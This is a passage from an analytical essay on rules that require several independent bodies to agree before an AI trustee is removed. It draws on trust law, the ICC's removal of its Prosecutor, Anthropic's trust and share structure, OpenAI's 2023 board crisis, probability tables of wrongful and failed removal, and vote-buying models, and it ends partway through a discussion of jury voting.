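# Removing AI Trustees Only When Several Independent Bodies Agree

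## What is a removal rule that needs several bodies to agree?

Under a multi-body removal rule, a person can be removed from office only if several separate institutions each agree to it. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would apply this rule to AI trustees, who are people or boards that hold power over an advanced AI system, or over the company that develops it, for the benefit of others. In the most ambitious versions, the trustees act for all of humanity. The institutions that must agree might be an assembly of states, a panel of judges and a citizens' panel, which is a random sample of ordinary people who hear evidence, deliberate and decide.

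The rule should make it hard for a government, a company or a faction to remove a trustee who is doing the job well, but it also makes it hard to remove one who is doing it badly. Most of the argument over these rules is about that tradeoff. Few people have written about such rules for AI. Nearly all the evidence comes by analogy from trust law, constitutions, international courts and the safekeeping of cryptocurrency, none of which involved control of a powerful AI system.

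### Why the usual removers are missing

A trust is a legal arrangement from the common-law countries. *1985 Trusts Convention*, an outline from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), defines it as an arrangement in which a settlor places assets under the control of a trustee, who manages them for a beneficiary or for a fixed purpose. If a grandmother leaves money with a bank for her grandson's schooling, she is the settlor, the bank is the trustee and the grandson is the beneficiary. An AI trustee would hold power instead of money, for instance the right to choose a developer's directors.

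In ACTEC Foundation's *Removal of Trustees*, the Oklahoma lawyer Jim Milton distinguishes removal under the trust's own terms, or by agreement of the settlor and all the beneficiaries, from removal by a court for cause. The Maine Legislature's *Removal of trustee*, that state's version of a model code, is typical. The settlor, a co-trustee or a beneficiary can ask a court to remove a trustee, and the court can also act on its own initiative. It may remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust, for a breakdown of cooperation among co-trustees that substantially impairs the trust's administration, or for unfitness, unwillingness or persistent failure to run the trust effectively. The court may also replace a trustee who is not at fault if circumstances have changed substantially or all the qualified beneficiaries request it, provided that the change serves all of them, does not conflict with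 a material purpose of the trust, and a suitable successor is available.

When the beneficiary is humanity, nobody can use this procedure. Eight billion people cannot all sign a request, many beneficiaries are not yet born, and it is unclear which court would hear the case. Charitable trusts pose a smaller version of this problem. According to CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a chapter for law students, the beneficiaries of a charitable trust have no standing to enforce the trustee's duties, so the state attorney general or another official does it for them. Minnesota law gives the state's attorney general the right to take part in court proceedings that may affect a charity's "uncertain or indefinite" beneficiaries.

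Humanity has no attorney general to enforce a trust on its behalf. A national attorney general could do this, but then a single government would control the removal, which is much of what people fear. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 opinion on climate change, and Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, takes the opinion as support for his own theory that sovereign states owe duties to people other than their citizens. But the trustees in that theory are states, which nobody can dismiss. The AI company Anthropic has a trust with no particular set of beneficiaries, but the company and some of its stockholders can enforce it, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

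### Keys and thresholds

Under a multi-body rule, several institutions stand in for humanity, each imperfectly. Each institution is a removal body, or key-holder, and its consent to the removal is its key. A k-of-n rule requires at least k of the n bodies to consent. The economists Sah and Stiglitz studied the general form in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), where a committee of n members accepts a project only if at least k of them approve it. Here the "members" are whole institutions and the "project" is a removal. Each institution also needs an internal threshold, which is the share of its own members' votes required for it to consent.

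It isn't obvious that each institution should count as one vote. In *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, the legal scholar Vermeule (2011) observed that people who defend second chambers or judicial review as a source of second opinions implicitly count each institution as one opinion. He asked why a legislature of hundreds and a court of a handful should count equally. His analysis also assumes that the bodies share a goal and differ only in what they know. That assumption fits the question of whether a trustee has committed a serious breach, but it fits less well when some of the people voting stand to gain or lose by the answer. In that case, the additional bodies serve another purpose, which is to make it harder to control the decision through bribery or intimidation.

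The International Criminal Court can remove one of its judges only if both the other judges and the member states agree. Under Article 46 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, two-thirds of the other judges must recommend removal, and two-thirds of the member states must then vote for it by secret ballot. With 18 judges and 125 member states, that means 12 of the other 17 judges and 84 states. The states alone can remove the court's Prosecutor, by an absolute majority of 63 votes.

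In July 2026 the states, whose vote alone was enough, removed the Prosecutor, Karim Khan, over alleged sexual misconduct, which he denied. Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026) reports that 82 of the 125 states voted in favour, and Just Security's *The Court That Removed Its Own Prosecutor* adds that 13 voted against and 15 abstained. The exact terms of a body's voting threshold can decide the outcome. The 82 votes were 86% of those cast for or against, but only 65.6% of all member states, two votes short of the number needed to remove a judge.

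A body that only advises cannot block a removal, however eminent its members. Before the vote, a panel of judges reviewed the investigators' findings and, according to Just Security, concluded that they did not establish misconduct under the applicable framework. The panel's role was advisory, and the states decided otherwise. If the rule had also required the panel's consent, Khan would have stayed.

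A k-of-n rule also does not specify the order of voting. When the court considers removing a judge, the other judges vote first, and the states vote only if those judges recommend removal. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy. It needs the same approvals as a committee that must be unanimous, but it can take much less work, because later bodies do not have to consider a case that the first one refuses.

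The idea has three main models. In US impeachment, the House of Representatives charges an official and the Senate can then remove them by a two-thirds vote. An amendment to the US Constitution needs broad support at the federal level and then the approval of three-quarters of the states. In multi-signature custody, a cryptocurrency wallet releases funds only when the holders of a set number of private keys, say three out of five, have signed the transaction.

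### Several bodies, or one body with a large majority

A single assembly with a high threshold would also make removal difficult, and it would be simpler to run. Some AI proposals use this design for other decisions. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, must reach consensus on every proactive decision. Consensus is the strictest possible threshold, but the decision still rests with one council that has one kind of member.

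Requiring two bodies to agree can amount to requiring a supermajority in one. The political scientist Przeworski (2009), in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, imagined sorting the members of one legislature into two houses, each of which votes by simple majority. If the sorting has nothing to do with the members' opinions, a bare majority overall will carry both houses. If supporters of a motion cluster in one house, it will not. Suppose 200 members sit in two houses of 100, and 120 of them favour a motion. With 60 supporters in each house, it passes. With 75 in one and 45 in the other, it fails despite 60% support overall. For two houses of equal size, Przeworski's formula reduces to a requirement that more than 1/(4(1 − p)) of all members support the motion, where p is the share of supporters who sit in the house with more of them. In the second case p is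 0.625, so the motion would need the support of more than two-thirds of all members.

Two bodies therefore behave like one body with a supermajority rule, and the size of that implied supermajority depends on how differently the two are composed. But a supermajority rule in a single assembly cannot require support from particular kinds of people. Any two-thirds of the assembly will satisfy a two-thirds rule, including a large enough bloc of allied governments. Grofman, Brunell and Feld (2012), in *Towards a theory of bicameralism*, trace the argument against treating the two arrangements as equivalent to the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who held in 1962 that the more two chambers differ in whom they represent, the less likely any one coalition is to control both. James Madison had made a similar argument in the *Federalist Papers*, where he thought "sinister combinations"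 less probable the less alike the two bodies were. By this reasoning, three assemblies of the same governments would add very little to one.

### Two ways to go wrong

A removal rule can fail in two ways. In a wrongful removal, a trustee who should have stayed is removed. In a failed removal, a trustee who should have gone stays because too few bodies consent. Sah and Stiglitz studied the same pair of errors in committees, which could accept bad projects or reject good ones. They showed that when the size of the committee is fixed, a higher k makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. For trustees, this means that each additional consent required makes wrongful removal rarer and failed removal more common. The size of these effects depends on how reliable the bodies are and how independently they decide.

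No demanding rule is therefore even-handed. Przeworski calls a voting rule neutral if it gives no option an advantage, and supermajority rules are not neutral because in practice they favour whatever is already in place. He grants that there can be good reasons for this, such as that some mistakes are worse than others, which is why criminal courts presume innocence. A multi-body rule similarly favours a sitting trustee, who benefits from every doubt and also from deadlock, when the bodies cannot reach a decision and the existing position continues by default. But a bad trustee who survives a vote still holds power over the AI system, whereas a guilty defendant who is acquitted does not usually hold a position of power.

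Capture, meaning control of a body's decision by an interested party, can lead to a good trustee being removed or a bad one being kept. If removal requires k of n bodies to agree, a party that wants to remove a good trustee has to win over k bodies, while a party that wants to keep a bad one has to stop n − k + 1 from consenting. When there are three bodies and all must agree, the first party needs three bodies and the second needs one.

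Even after a removal, people may not agree on whether it was an error. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the International Criminal Court, objects that the states removed Khan although no judicial or disciplinary panel had found his guilt proved beyond reasonable doubt, and that they improvised much of the procedure. Just Security defends the outcome, arguing that the states had to judge fitness for office, as in an impeachment, not criminal guilt; that the advisory judges had heard no witnesses; and that no two of the court's regional groups together could have supplied 82 votes. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the investigators' report and the judges' opinion are both confidential. Giving the judges a veto would have reduced the risk of wrongful removal but increased the risk of failed removal, so whether someone wishes they had held one will depend on which error that person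 fears more.

### A three-body example

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Three bodies decide whether an AI trustee stays: an assembly of the 193 United Nations member states with one vote each, a panel of nine judges, and a panel of 150 citizens.

| Body | Members | Internal threshold | Votes needed to consent | Votes that can prevent consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of states | 193 | two-thirds | 129 | 65 |
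| Panel of judges | 9 | two-thirds | 6 | 4 |
| Citizens' panel | 150 | 60% | 90 | 61 |

The thresholds apply to the full membership, so an abstention or an empty chair has the same effect as a vote to keep the trustee.

In the all-three version (k = 3), the trustee is removed only if every body consents. In the two-of-three version (k = 2), any two are enough. Suppose 135 states, five of the nine judges and 98 citizens vote for removal, so that the states and citizens reach their thresholds but the judges fall one vote short. The trustee is removed under the two-of-three version but stays under the all-three version, even though a majority in each body voted for removal.

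The choice of version also changes which small groups can decide whether a trustee stays. Under all-three, four judges can keep a trustee in office against every state and every citizen on the panel. Two-of-three ends that power, because two bodies must then fail to approve the removal, which takes at least four judges and 61 citizens. But it also makes removal easier. Six judges and 90 citizens could dismiss a trustee whom all 193 states wanted to keep, and powerful governments might well refuse to join a scheme that allowed this.

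The number of members in a body is only a rough guide to how hard it is to capture. Four judges may be hard to capture if they have secure tenure and care about their reputations. One powerful state might sway many of a group of sixty-five governments with a single threat.

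## Who can remove the trustees of AI companies today?

Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have each given a separate body the power to choose some or all of their directors. Anthropic's is a trust and OpenAI's is a nonprofit foundation, and each is supposed to hold the company to its mission of benefiting humanity. These bodies are the closest existing examples of AI trustees. No assembly of states or citizens' panel votes on who serves in either one, and the debate about overruling them has mostly concerned investors, founders and employees.

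### Anthropic's trust and its share classes

In 2023, Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described as an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It also described arrangements to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share, Class T, that lets it elect directors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it kept this arrangement and issued a second special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust now elects four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote.

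Anthropic has five classes of share. The descriptions below combine Zinner's account of the final prospectus with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to begin the offering.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary shareholders, including the public | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them |
| F | The co-founders' company | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
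| T | The trust | Electing and removing four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Only Classes A and N carry a claim on the company's profits. With 50.1% of the general vote, the founders can win any general vote without help, so they effectively choose three directors, but they have no vote on the four chosen by the trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two powers together as if they were shares of a single vote, because they apply to different decisions.

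The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it looks. According to Zinner, one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. A seat can also be empty. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that in early October the board had only three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so the trust's directors would have lost a vote that split along those lines.

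The trustees' power over the AI is indirect. They choose directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives decide how to build and release Anthropic's models. Popular AI notes that the S-1 explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report in German, describes the trust as opaque and adds that it can stop some company decisions. The trustees' power to replace most of the board is greater than their power to stop decisions. Someone who captured the trust could not give orders to Anthropic's engineers directly, but could install directors who would appoint a chief executive willing to give those orders.

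### Trustees who choose trustees

Control of the trust therefore depends on who can appoint and remove the trustees. They appoint one another by majority vote. Zinner reports that each can serve an unlimited number of one-year terms, and that one of the five posts was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

Yearly renewal lets the trustees drop a colleague without having to prove misconduct, but the decision rests with a single, very small body. With four trustees in office, three votes make a majority, so anyone who wanted to remove a good trustee at the end of a term would need to persuade three people. Three bad trustees could also keep renewing one another, so a one-year term limits the damage only if the trustees are willing to refuse renewal.

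The trustees must notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board before they appoint anyone. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Notice gives the committee time to object in private, which may influence trustees who want a good working relationship with the company, but the trustees can go ahead without its consent.

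The trust's membership does change. In January 2026 the trust announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, and two trustees left (Anthropic, 2026). In October the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) linked his arrival to the growing pressure that a share offering would place on Anthropic's governance. Such ordinary turnover is poor evidence of what would happen if others wanted to remove a trustee who wanted to stay.

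A lawsuit by the company or its stockholders is another possible check, but according to Morley and colleagues, the stockholders must have held a large enough share of the company for long enough. These conditions keep out people who buy a few shares in order to sue, so the outsiders best placed to sue the trustees are large, long-standing investors. A member of the public who believes that the trustees have abandoned the mission has no equivalent right under that provision.

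### The stockholders' failsafe

The trust's designers wanted a way to correct its trustees. Morley and colleagues, who helped to design it, set out three ways of amending the trust. The one that has drawn most of the criticism lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. They call this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions and say it protects stockholders' interests. Anthropic regarded the whole arrangement as a modest experiment, so it needed some way to correct the design if it turned out badly.

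The required supermajority was to grow over time. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work whose entries are checked by an AI model, lists the threshold before November 2025 as 75% of voting power, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred stock. Later reports put it at 85% of voting power. The alternative to this supermajority route relied on majorities among the founders and the holders of preferred stock, the class that Anthropic's early investors typically bought.

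Morley and colleagues give two reasons for the increase. The company would learn from experience, so it would have less need to revise the design, and commitment would matter more as its technology became more powerful. The first reason is sound if the early years test the trust, but if the trustees never seriously oppose the company in those years, the company would learn little about how they behave when they do. The second reason covers only the error of investors pushing aside a good trustee. More powerful AI also makes it worse for a bad trustee to stay, and a rising threshold makes that trustee harder to remove.

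From 2023 onwards, critics in online forums argued that if investors could undo the trust, it might have little power in the disputes for which Anthropic had created it. The company had not published the thresholds, so outsiders could not tell how many investors would have to agree, or whether two or three large ones would be enough.

One suggestion in the forum debate was to require many independent decision-makers to overrule the trustees. This is probably the closest that published discussion of AI companies has come to a multi-body removal rule. A high voting threshold does not guarantee many independent decision-makers, because stockholder votes are counted by share, not by person. If four investors held 30%, 25%, 20% and 10% of a company's votes, they could meet an 85% threshold by themselves. If a thousand investors held equal stakes, 850 of them would have to agree.

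Anthropic's new share structure changes who would have influence over such a vote. By Zinner's figures, Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock after the offering, before the underwriters bought their extra shares. Both hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. An 85% threshold applied to the general vote would therefore give these two companies no direct say, but it would give a veto to the founders, who hold 50.1% of that vote. To reach 85%, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points from the ordinary shareholders, or about 70% of those shareholders' votes. At 75%, they would need only about half. These calculations are illustrative, because the terms of the new charter and the trust agreement determine whether any such threshold survived the share offering and which classes it counts.

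### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders would largely run the company as long as they held their special share, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust.

Ordinary voting does not give founders and employees power over the trust's four directors. The founders' share carries no vote in electing them, and the employees' shares carry votes only on certain limited matters. The trust elects these directors and can remove them. To gain that power, a coalition of founders and employees would have to change the structure itself, for example by cancelling the Class T share or converting it into ordinary stock.

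Loops found no provision in the company's charter before the offering that would let other shareholders override the trust. The charter did allow Class T stock to be converted into common stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. This rule requires several bodies to agree, but it is peculiar because one of them is the trust that would lose power. Loops inferred that any means of dissolving the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Morley and colleagues' account of the failsafe is consistent with that inference.

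Loops also expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the offering, and the S-1 described new classes of stock for the founders and employees. Reuters reported that, according to the filing, the Class T stock might cease to exist or pass to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission. The company said this was to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." If either happened, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public-benefit purpose. Anthropic has therefore planned for the possibility that the trust loses its power, but the filing doesn't show that founders and employees can cause that loss.

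Mowshowitz's claim is therefore right only if the founders and employees can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The share classes alone do not show whether they can, and Popular AI's description of Class E as a vote on "specified protections" is consistent with either answer. If the trustees must also agree, the employees' vote is an extra safeguard for the trust, but if they need not, it is the only thing that prevents the founders from acting alone.

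If he is right, Anthropic's trustees can be overruled only when the founders and the employees both agree, which is better than leaving the decision to the founders alone. The employees might refuse to support a change that they thought reckless. But they work for a company the founders run, so the two groups are much less independent than a court and an assembly of states would be. Many employees also own stock, so a trustee who wanted to delay a profitable model could threaten both groups' finances. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the trustee was at fault.

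If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to Popular AI. A dispute among the founders would increase the influence of ordinary investors. After most of the founders have left and their share has gone, Reuters reports, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. This would slow any attempt to take over the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, though he thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Who can remove its trustees would then matter more.

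### OpenAI and the limits of formal power

OpenAI is the clearest case of people in a trustee-like position losing their posts. Until 2025, the directors of its nonprofit controlled the for-profit business. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left.

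Neither the employees nor the investors had a formal vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. But nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), which would have left the directors in control of a company with almost no staff. This pressure forced the directors out without anyone having to remove them, so a rule that required three outside bodies to approve a removal would not have prevented their departure.

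It is still unclear whether the directors were wrongly removed. Fortune reports that they fired Altman partly out of concern about safety, while an independent review found a breakdown in trust between them and Altman. Stokel-Walker calls the exact dynamics contested. If the directors were defending the mission, the employees and investors forced out trustees who should have stayed. If they had misjudged Altman, the same pressure corrected a serious mistake faster than any formal procedure could have.

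The legal scholar Fried is more worried about directors whom nobody can remove. He compares OpenAI's arrangement with that of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could take positions that hurt its parent company, Unilever. Seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion in pension-fund investments from Unilever. Fried told Fortune that these directors could act as they liked, however badly it affected Unilever, and were difficult to remove. He called the arrangement ill-considered and had assumed that nobody would copy it.

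Fried's comparison shows a real drawback of protecting trustees, but the two cases ended differently. The ice-cream maker's directors could resist a parent company that disliked their decisions. OpenAI's directors also had strong legal protection, but it lasted less than a week once the staff turned against them. Harm to an owner is also a different test from harm to a mission. An AI trustee who delays the release of a dangerous model may cost investors a great deal of money, but that cannot be enough to justify removing a trustee who is meant to put humanity first.

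OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company. This power is wider than that of Anthropic's trustees, who choose only four of seven directors. The Foundation can use it without any other body's consent, so an interested party that gained control of the Foundation's board would also gain the power to appoint the company's directors.

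Oversight by the attorneys general is the one clear difference from Anthropic. Because the Foundation is a charity, they can go to court if its directors breach their legal duties. Either can sue without the other, but a judge must agree before anything is ordered. This is the closest either company comes to a check by two separate outside bodies. It is narrower than a removal vote because it requires a breach of the law, and a trustee can make terrible decisions about AI without breaking the law.

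Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by the company as well as those of its stockholders, but the people affected have no share class of their own. At OpenAI, the attorneys general can at least defend the Foundation's charitable purpose, which is to benefit all of humanity, but each answers to the voters of a single American state.

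## How do extra bodies change the odds of capture and of deadlock?

The trustees of Anthropic and OpenAI have never faced a removal vote by several outside bodies, so nobody can count how often such votes go wrong. We can make a rough estimate using probability theory. The simplest calculation assumes that each body judges the trustee honestly but sometimes makes mistakes, and that the bodies' mistakes are independent. The estimate doesn't hold if one influence sways all the bodies at once.

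### Honest mistakes

Let c be the probability that a body consents to a removal. If all n bodies have the same c, the probability that at least k of them consent is

P = Σ C(n, j) × c^j × (1 − c)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways of choosing j bodies out of n. This is the binomial formula. Each term is the probability that exactly j bodies consent, and the sum covers every outcome in which the trustee loses office.

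Suppose each body has a 0.1 probability of wrongly backing the removal of a good trustee and a 0.3 probability of failing to back the removal of a bad one. For a good trustee, c is 0.1 and P is the probability of wrongful removal. For a bad trustee, c is 0.7 and the probability of failed removal is 1 − P. Under a two-of-three rule, a good trustee has a 0.028 probability of being removed, which is the sum of the probability that exactly two bodies err (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027) and the probability that all three err (0.1³ = 0.001).

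| Rule | Wrongful removal | Failed removal |
|---|---|---|
| A single body | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| One of three | 0.271 | 0.027 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.216 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.657 |
| Three of five | 0.009 | 0.163 |
| All five | 0.00001 | 0.832 |

Requiring all three bodies to agree almost eliminates wrongful removal, but it leaves a bad trustee in office about two times in three. Requiring two of three makes both errors less likely than relying on a single body, because at least two bodies must make the same mistake. If each body errs with probability e, this happens with probability 3e² − 2e³. That is smaller than e by e(1 − e)(1 − 2e), which is positive whenever e is between zero and one half. If the bodies were wrong more often than right, adding more of them would make matters worse.

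Extra bodies can therefore reduce both errors if the threshold stays near half. Requiring three of five bodies to agree improves on two of three in both columns. If designers require all the bodies to agree, each added body makes a bad trustee harder to remove.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986) used similar reasoning in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* to compare two ways of organising an economy. In a hierarchy, every level must approve a project, just as all three bodies must approve a removal under an all-three rule. In what they called a polyarchy, any one unit can approve a project alone, as under a one-of-three rule. Even if the people in both are equally competent, the hierarchy rejects more good projects and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones.

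In their later work on committees, Sah and Stiglitz looked for the level of consensus that does best overall. For trustees, that level depends on how harmful each error is and how often trustees who face a vote deserve removal. In the example above, moving from two of three to all three cuts wrongful removal by 2.7 percentage points and raises failed removal by 44.1 points. If a challenged trustee is as likely to be good as bad, the stricter rule is better only if a wrongful removal does more than 16 times as much harm as a failed one. One of three is best only if a wrongful removal does less than about 0.8 times as much harm. Between those values, two of three is best.

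The all-three rule looks better if most challenges are baseless. Suppose hostile governments bring nine cases against good trustees for every case against a bad one. The rule is then better if wrongly removing a good trustee is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as failing to remove a bad one. So a supporter of the rule needs to believe either that wrongful removal is far worse than failed removal or that most attempts at removal will be malicious. Both beliefs are defensible, but no evidence from AI supports either, and nobody has measured the error rates of such bodies.

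A body's error rate also depends on its internal voting threshold, and can be calculated by applying the binomial formula to its members. Suppose each of nine judges has a 0.1 probability of wrongly voting against a good trustee and a 0.3 probability of failing to vote against a bad one. If five votes are enough, the panel fails to act against a bad trustee 10% of the time. If it needs six, as in the three-body example, the figure rises to 27%, while the probability that the panel wrongly consents to removing a good trustee, already small at 0.09%, falls to 0.006%. A supermajority rule inside every body therefore gives the trustee a second layer of protection on top of the requirement that every body agree.

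### Attackers choose their targets

Honest mistakes happen at random, but someone who wants to capture the decision will target the weakest point. For the three-body example, the next table shows how many bodies are needed to force a removal (k) or block one (n − k + 1), and the fewest individual votes that would achieve each.

| Rule | Bodies needed to force removal | Fewest votes to force it | Bodies needed to block removal | Fewest votes to block it |
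|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 | 6 | 3 | 130 |
| Two of three | 2 | 96 | 2 | 65 |
| All three | 3 | 225 | 1 | 4 |

Under the all-three rule, an attacker must win over 225 people and governments to force a removal. To block one, the attacker needs only 65 states, four judges or 61 citizens, whichever is easiest to win over. The four judges need not even vote against removal, because their absence is enough to block it.

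Suppose an attacker has a 0.2 probability of capturing each body. Under the all-three rule, an attacker trying to remove a good trustee succeeds 0.8% of the time, and one trying to keep a bad trustee in place succeeds 48.8% of the time. Under a two-of-three rule, each succeeds 10.4% of the time. Forcing a removal and blocking one take the same number of bodies when k, the number of bodies that must agree out of n, is (n + 1)/2, so a designer equally afraid of both attackers should want a bare majority of an odd number of bodies.

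It therefore matters who the likely attackers are. A government that resents a trustee's independence will try to force a removal, while a trustee who has gone bad will try to block one and may have the resources of an AI developer. Someone who controls a powerful AI system could be far better at finding four persuadable judges than any politician under threat of impeachment has been. This is speculation, but it affects whether the blocking group that is easiest to capture is large enough.

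### What it costs to buy a vote

How hard it is to capture a body depends on the price of its members' votes as well as the number needed. Economists and political scientists have modeled vote-buying, mostly in legislatures, and their models also apply to a panel of judges or an assembly of states. The payment could be cash, aid, a job or a dropped investigation.

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) shows that buying more votes than a majority requires can be cheaper than buying just enough to win, if a rival gets the last chance to respond. Suppose a hostile government wants to remove the trustee and needs six of the nine judges to consent. An ally of the trustee is willing to spend up to $1 million to win judges back. For simplicity, assume the judges have no opinions and side with whoever pays more.

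If the government buys six judges, the ally needs to win back only one, so the government must pay each of the six $1 million to keep the ally from outbidding it. That comes to $6 million. If it buys all nine, the ally has to win back four, and paying each judge $250,000 is enough to make that unaffordable. The total is then $2.25 million, which is $3.75 million less, even though the government buys three more judges than it seemed to need.

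The cost of buying votes depends on the judges' own opinions. If each judge wants an extra $500,000 to vote against conscience, buying eight costs slightly less than buying nine. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed how the cheapest coalition depends on such preferences, and corrected one of the conditions that Groseclose and Snyder gave for a bare majority to be cheapest. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, ran the first laboratory test of the model. Their subjects bought supermajorities, though the model predicted behaviour less well when the rivals made their offers at the same time.

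Under the all-three rule, the trustee's ally needs to win back only one body, so the government must make every body too expensive to win back. If the ally has $1 million, that takes $2.25 million for the judges, about $2.5 million for the citizens and about $3 million for the states, or $7.7 million altogether. If the ally instead buys first and the government makes the last offer with $1 million, the ally still has to hold only one body. It can do this for about $1.5 million by paying all 193 states, because the government would then have to win back 129 of them.

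If the states decided alone, forcing a removal would cost about $3 million and blocking one about $1.5 million. Adding the judges and citizens, each with a veto, raises the cost of forcing a removal to $7.7 million but leaves the cost of blocking one unchanged. The dollar amounts are arbitrary, and real judges don't sell their votes to the highest bidder, but the gap doesn't depend on the amounts. It exists because an attacker must capture all three bodies to force a removal but only one of them to block it.

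A vote buyer who has no rival may need almost no money. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, describes a developer who wants to buy a green space from three neighbours for a very low price and cover it with houses. All three would lose by the sale, but two votes are enough to approve it. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation for the loss if that vote is decisive.

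Each neighbour now has a reason to vote yes. If the other two vote the same way, the neighbour's vote doesn't change the outcome, and voting yes earns a penny. If the other two split, the neighbour's vote is decisive, and the developer will cover the whole loss. All three therefore vote yes, so nobody's vote is decisive and the developer gets the land for three pennies. Dal Bó proved that this works for committees of any size under any majority rule short of unanimity.

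He offers the result as one explanation of why political favours look so cheap. He cites US figures in which the benefits interest groups received were worth, on average, around 10,000 times what they spent. This ratio is weak evidence for his mechanism, because some groups would have received the benefits anyway.

Unanimity defeats the developer, because every yes vote is decisive and all three neighbours must receive full compensation. An all-three removal rule doesn't give the same protection, because it requires unanimity among the bodies, not among their members. Suppose a hostile government makes the developer's offer to all 352 members of the three bodies. If they all accept, every body passes its threshold with more votes than it needs, so no single vote is decisive and the government removes a good trustee for $3.52. Someone protecting a bad trustee could make the same offer to the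 judges alone and spend nine cents.

The trick depends on conditions that the rule's designers can influence. The key one, according to Dal Bó (2007), is that the buyer can reward decisive votes differently from others. The buyer therefore has to know how each member voted, and the members have to believe that the buyer will pay. The members must also care only about the result. A judge who would lose their reputation by casting a corrupt vote loses it even if the vote isn't decisive, so the buyer has to compensate that judge in every case. Capture also stops being free if the members can make binding agreements with one another to refuse the buyer's offers.

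A secret ballot prevents a vote buyer from checking who kept the bargain, but it also hides a corrupt vote from everyone who might punish it. Dal Bó concludes that secrecy works best when voters mainly care about the outcome, and that open voting works best when they are deterred mainly by the personal consequences of voting the wrong way. He uses this to explain why general elections are secret while legislators vote on the record.

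There is a strong case for keeping the citizens' panel's votes secret. Its members have no constituents and no careers as panellists to protect, so publishing their votes would mostly help people who wanted to bribe or threaten them. The case is weaker for judges who sign reasoned opinions, because they have more to lose from an indefensible vote. It is less clear whether states should vote in secret. The International Criminal Court's member states do so on removals, which makes it harder for a powerful state to punish a small one for its vote but also prevents the small state's public from finding out how its government voted.

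Secrecy can also fail in a small body. If nine judges announce a result of 9–0, everyone knows how each of them voted. Announcing only whether the panel reached its threshold would mostly avoid this.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, studied a buyer who wants to be certain of winning even if the members coordinate against the offer. The cheapest method is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority. Each member accepts, believing the proposal will pass anyway. They found that a demanding threshold combined with diverse members makes capture more expensive. This supports choosing dissimilar bodies, but the buyer in their model wants a proposal to pass, whereas a demanding threshold helps someone who wants a removal to fail.

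### Voting against one's own evidence

Members may also vote against what they believe without being bribed. In 1998 the game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that honest jurors may do this, and that juries can therefore convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under a majority rule.

When conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror who thinks the defendant innocent can change the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. In that case, the others have presumably seen evidence of guilt, so the juror's own impression is probably mistaken. A juror who reasons this way may vote to convict despite doubting the defendant's guilt.

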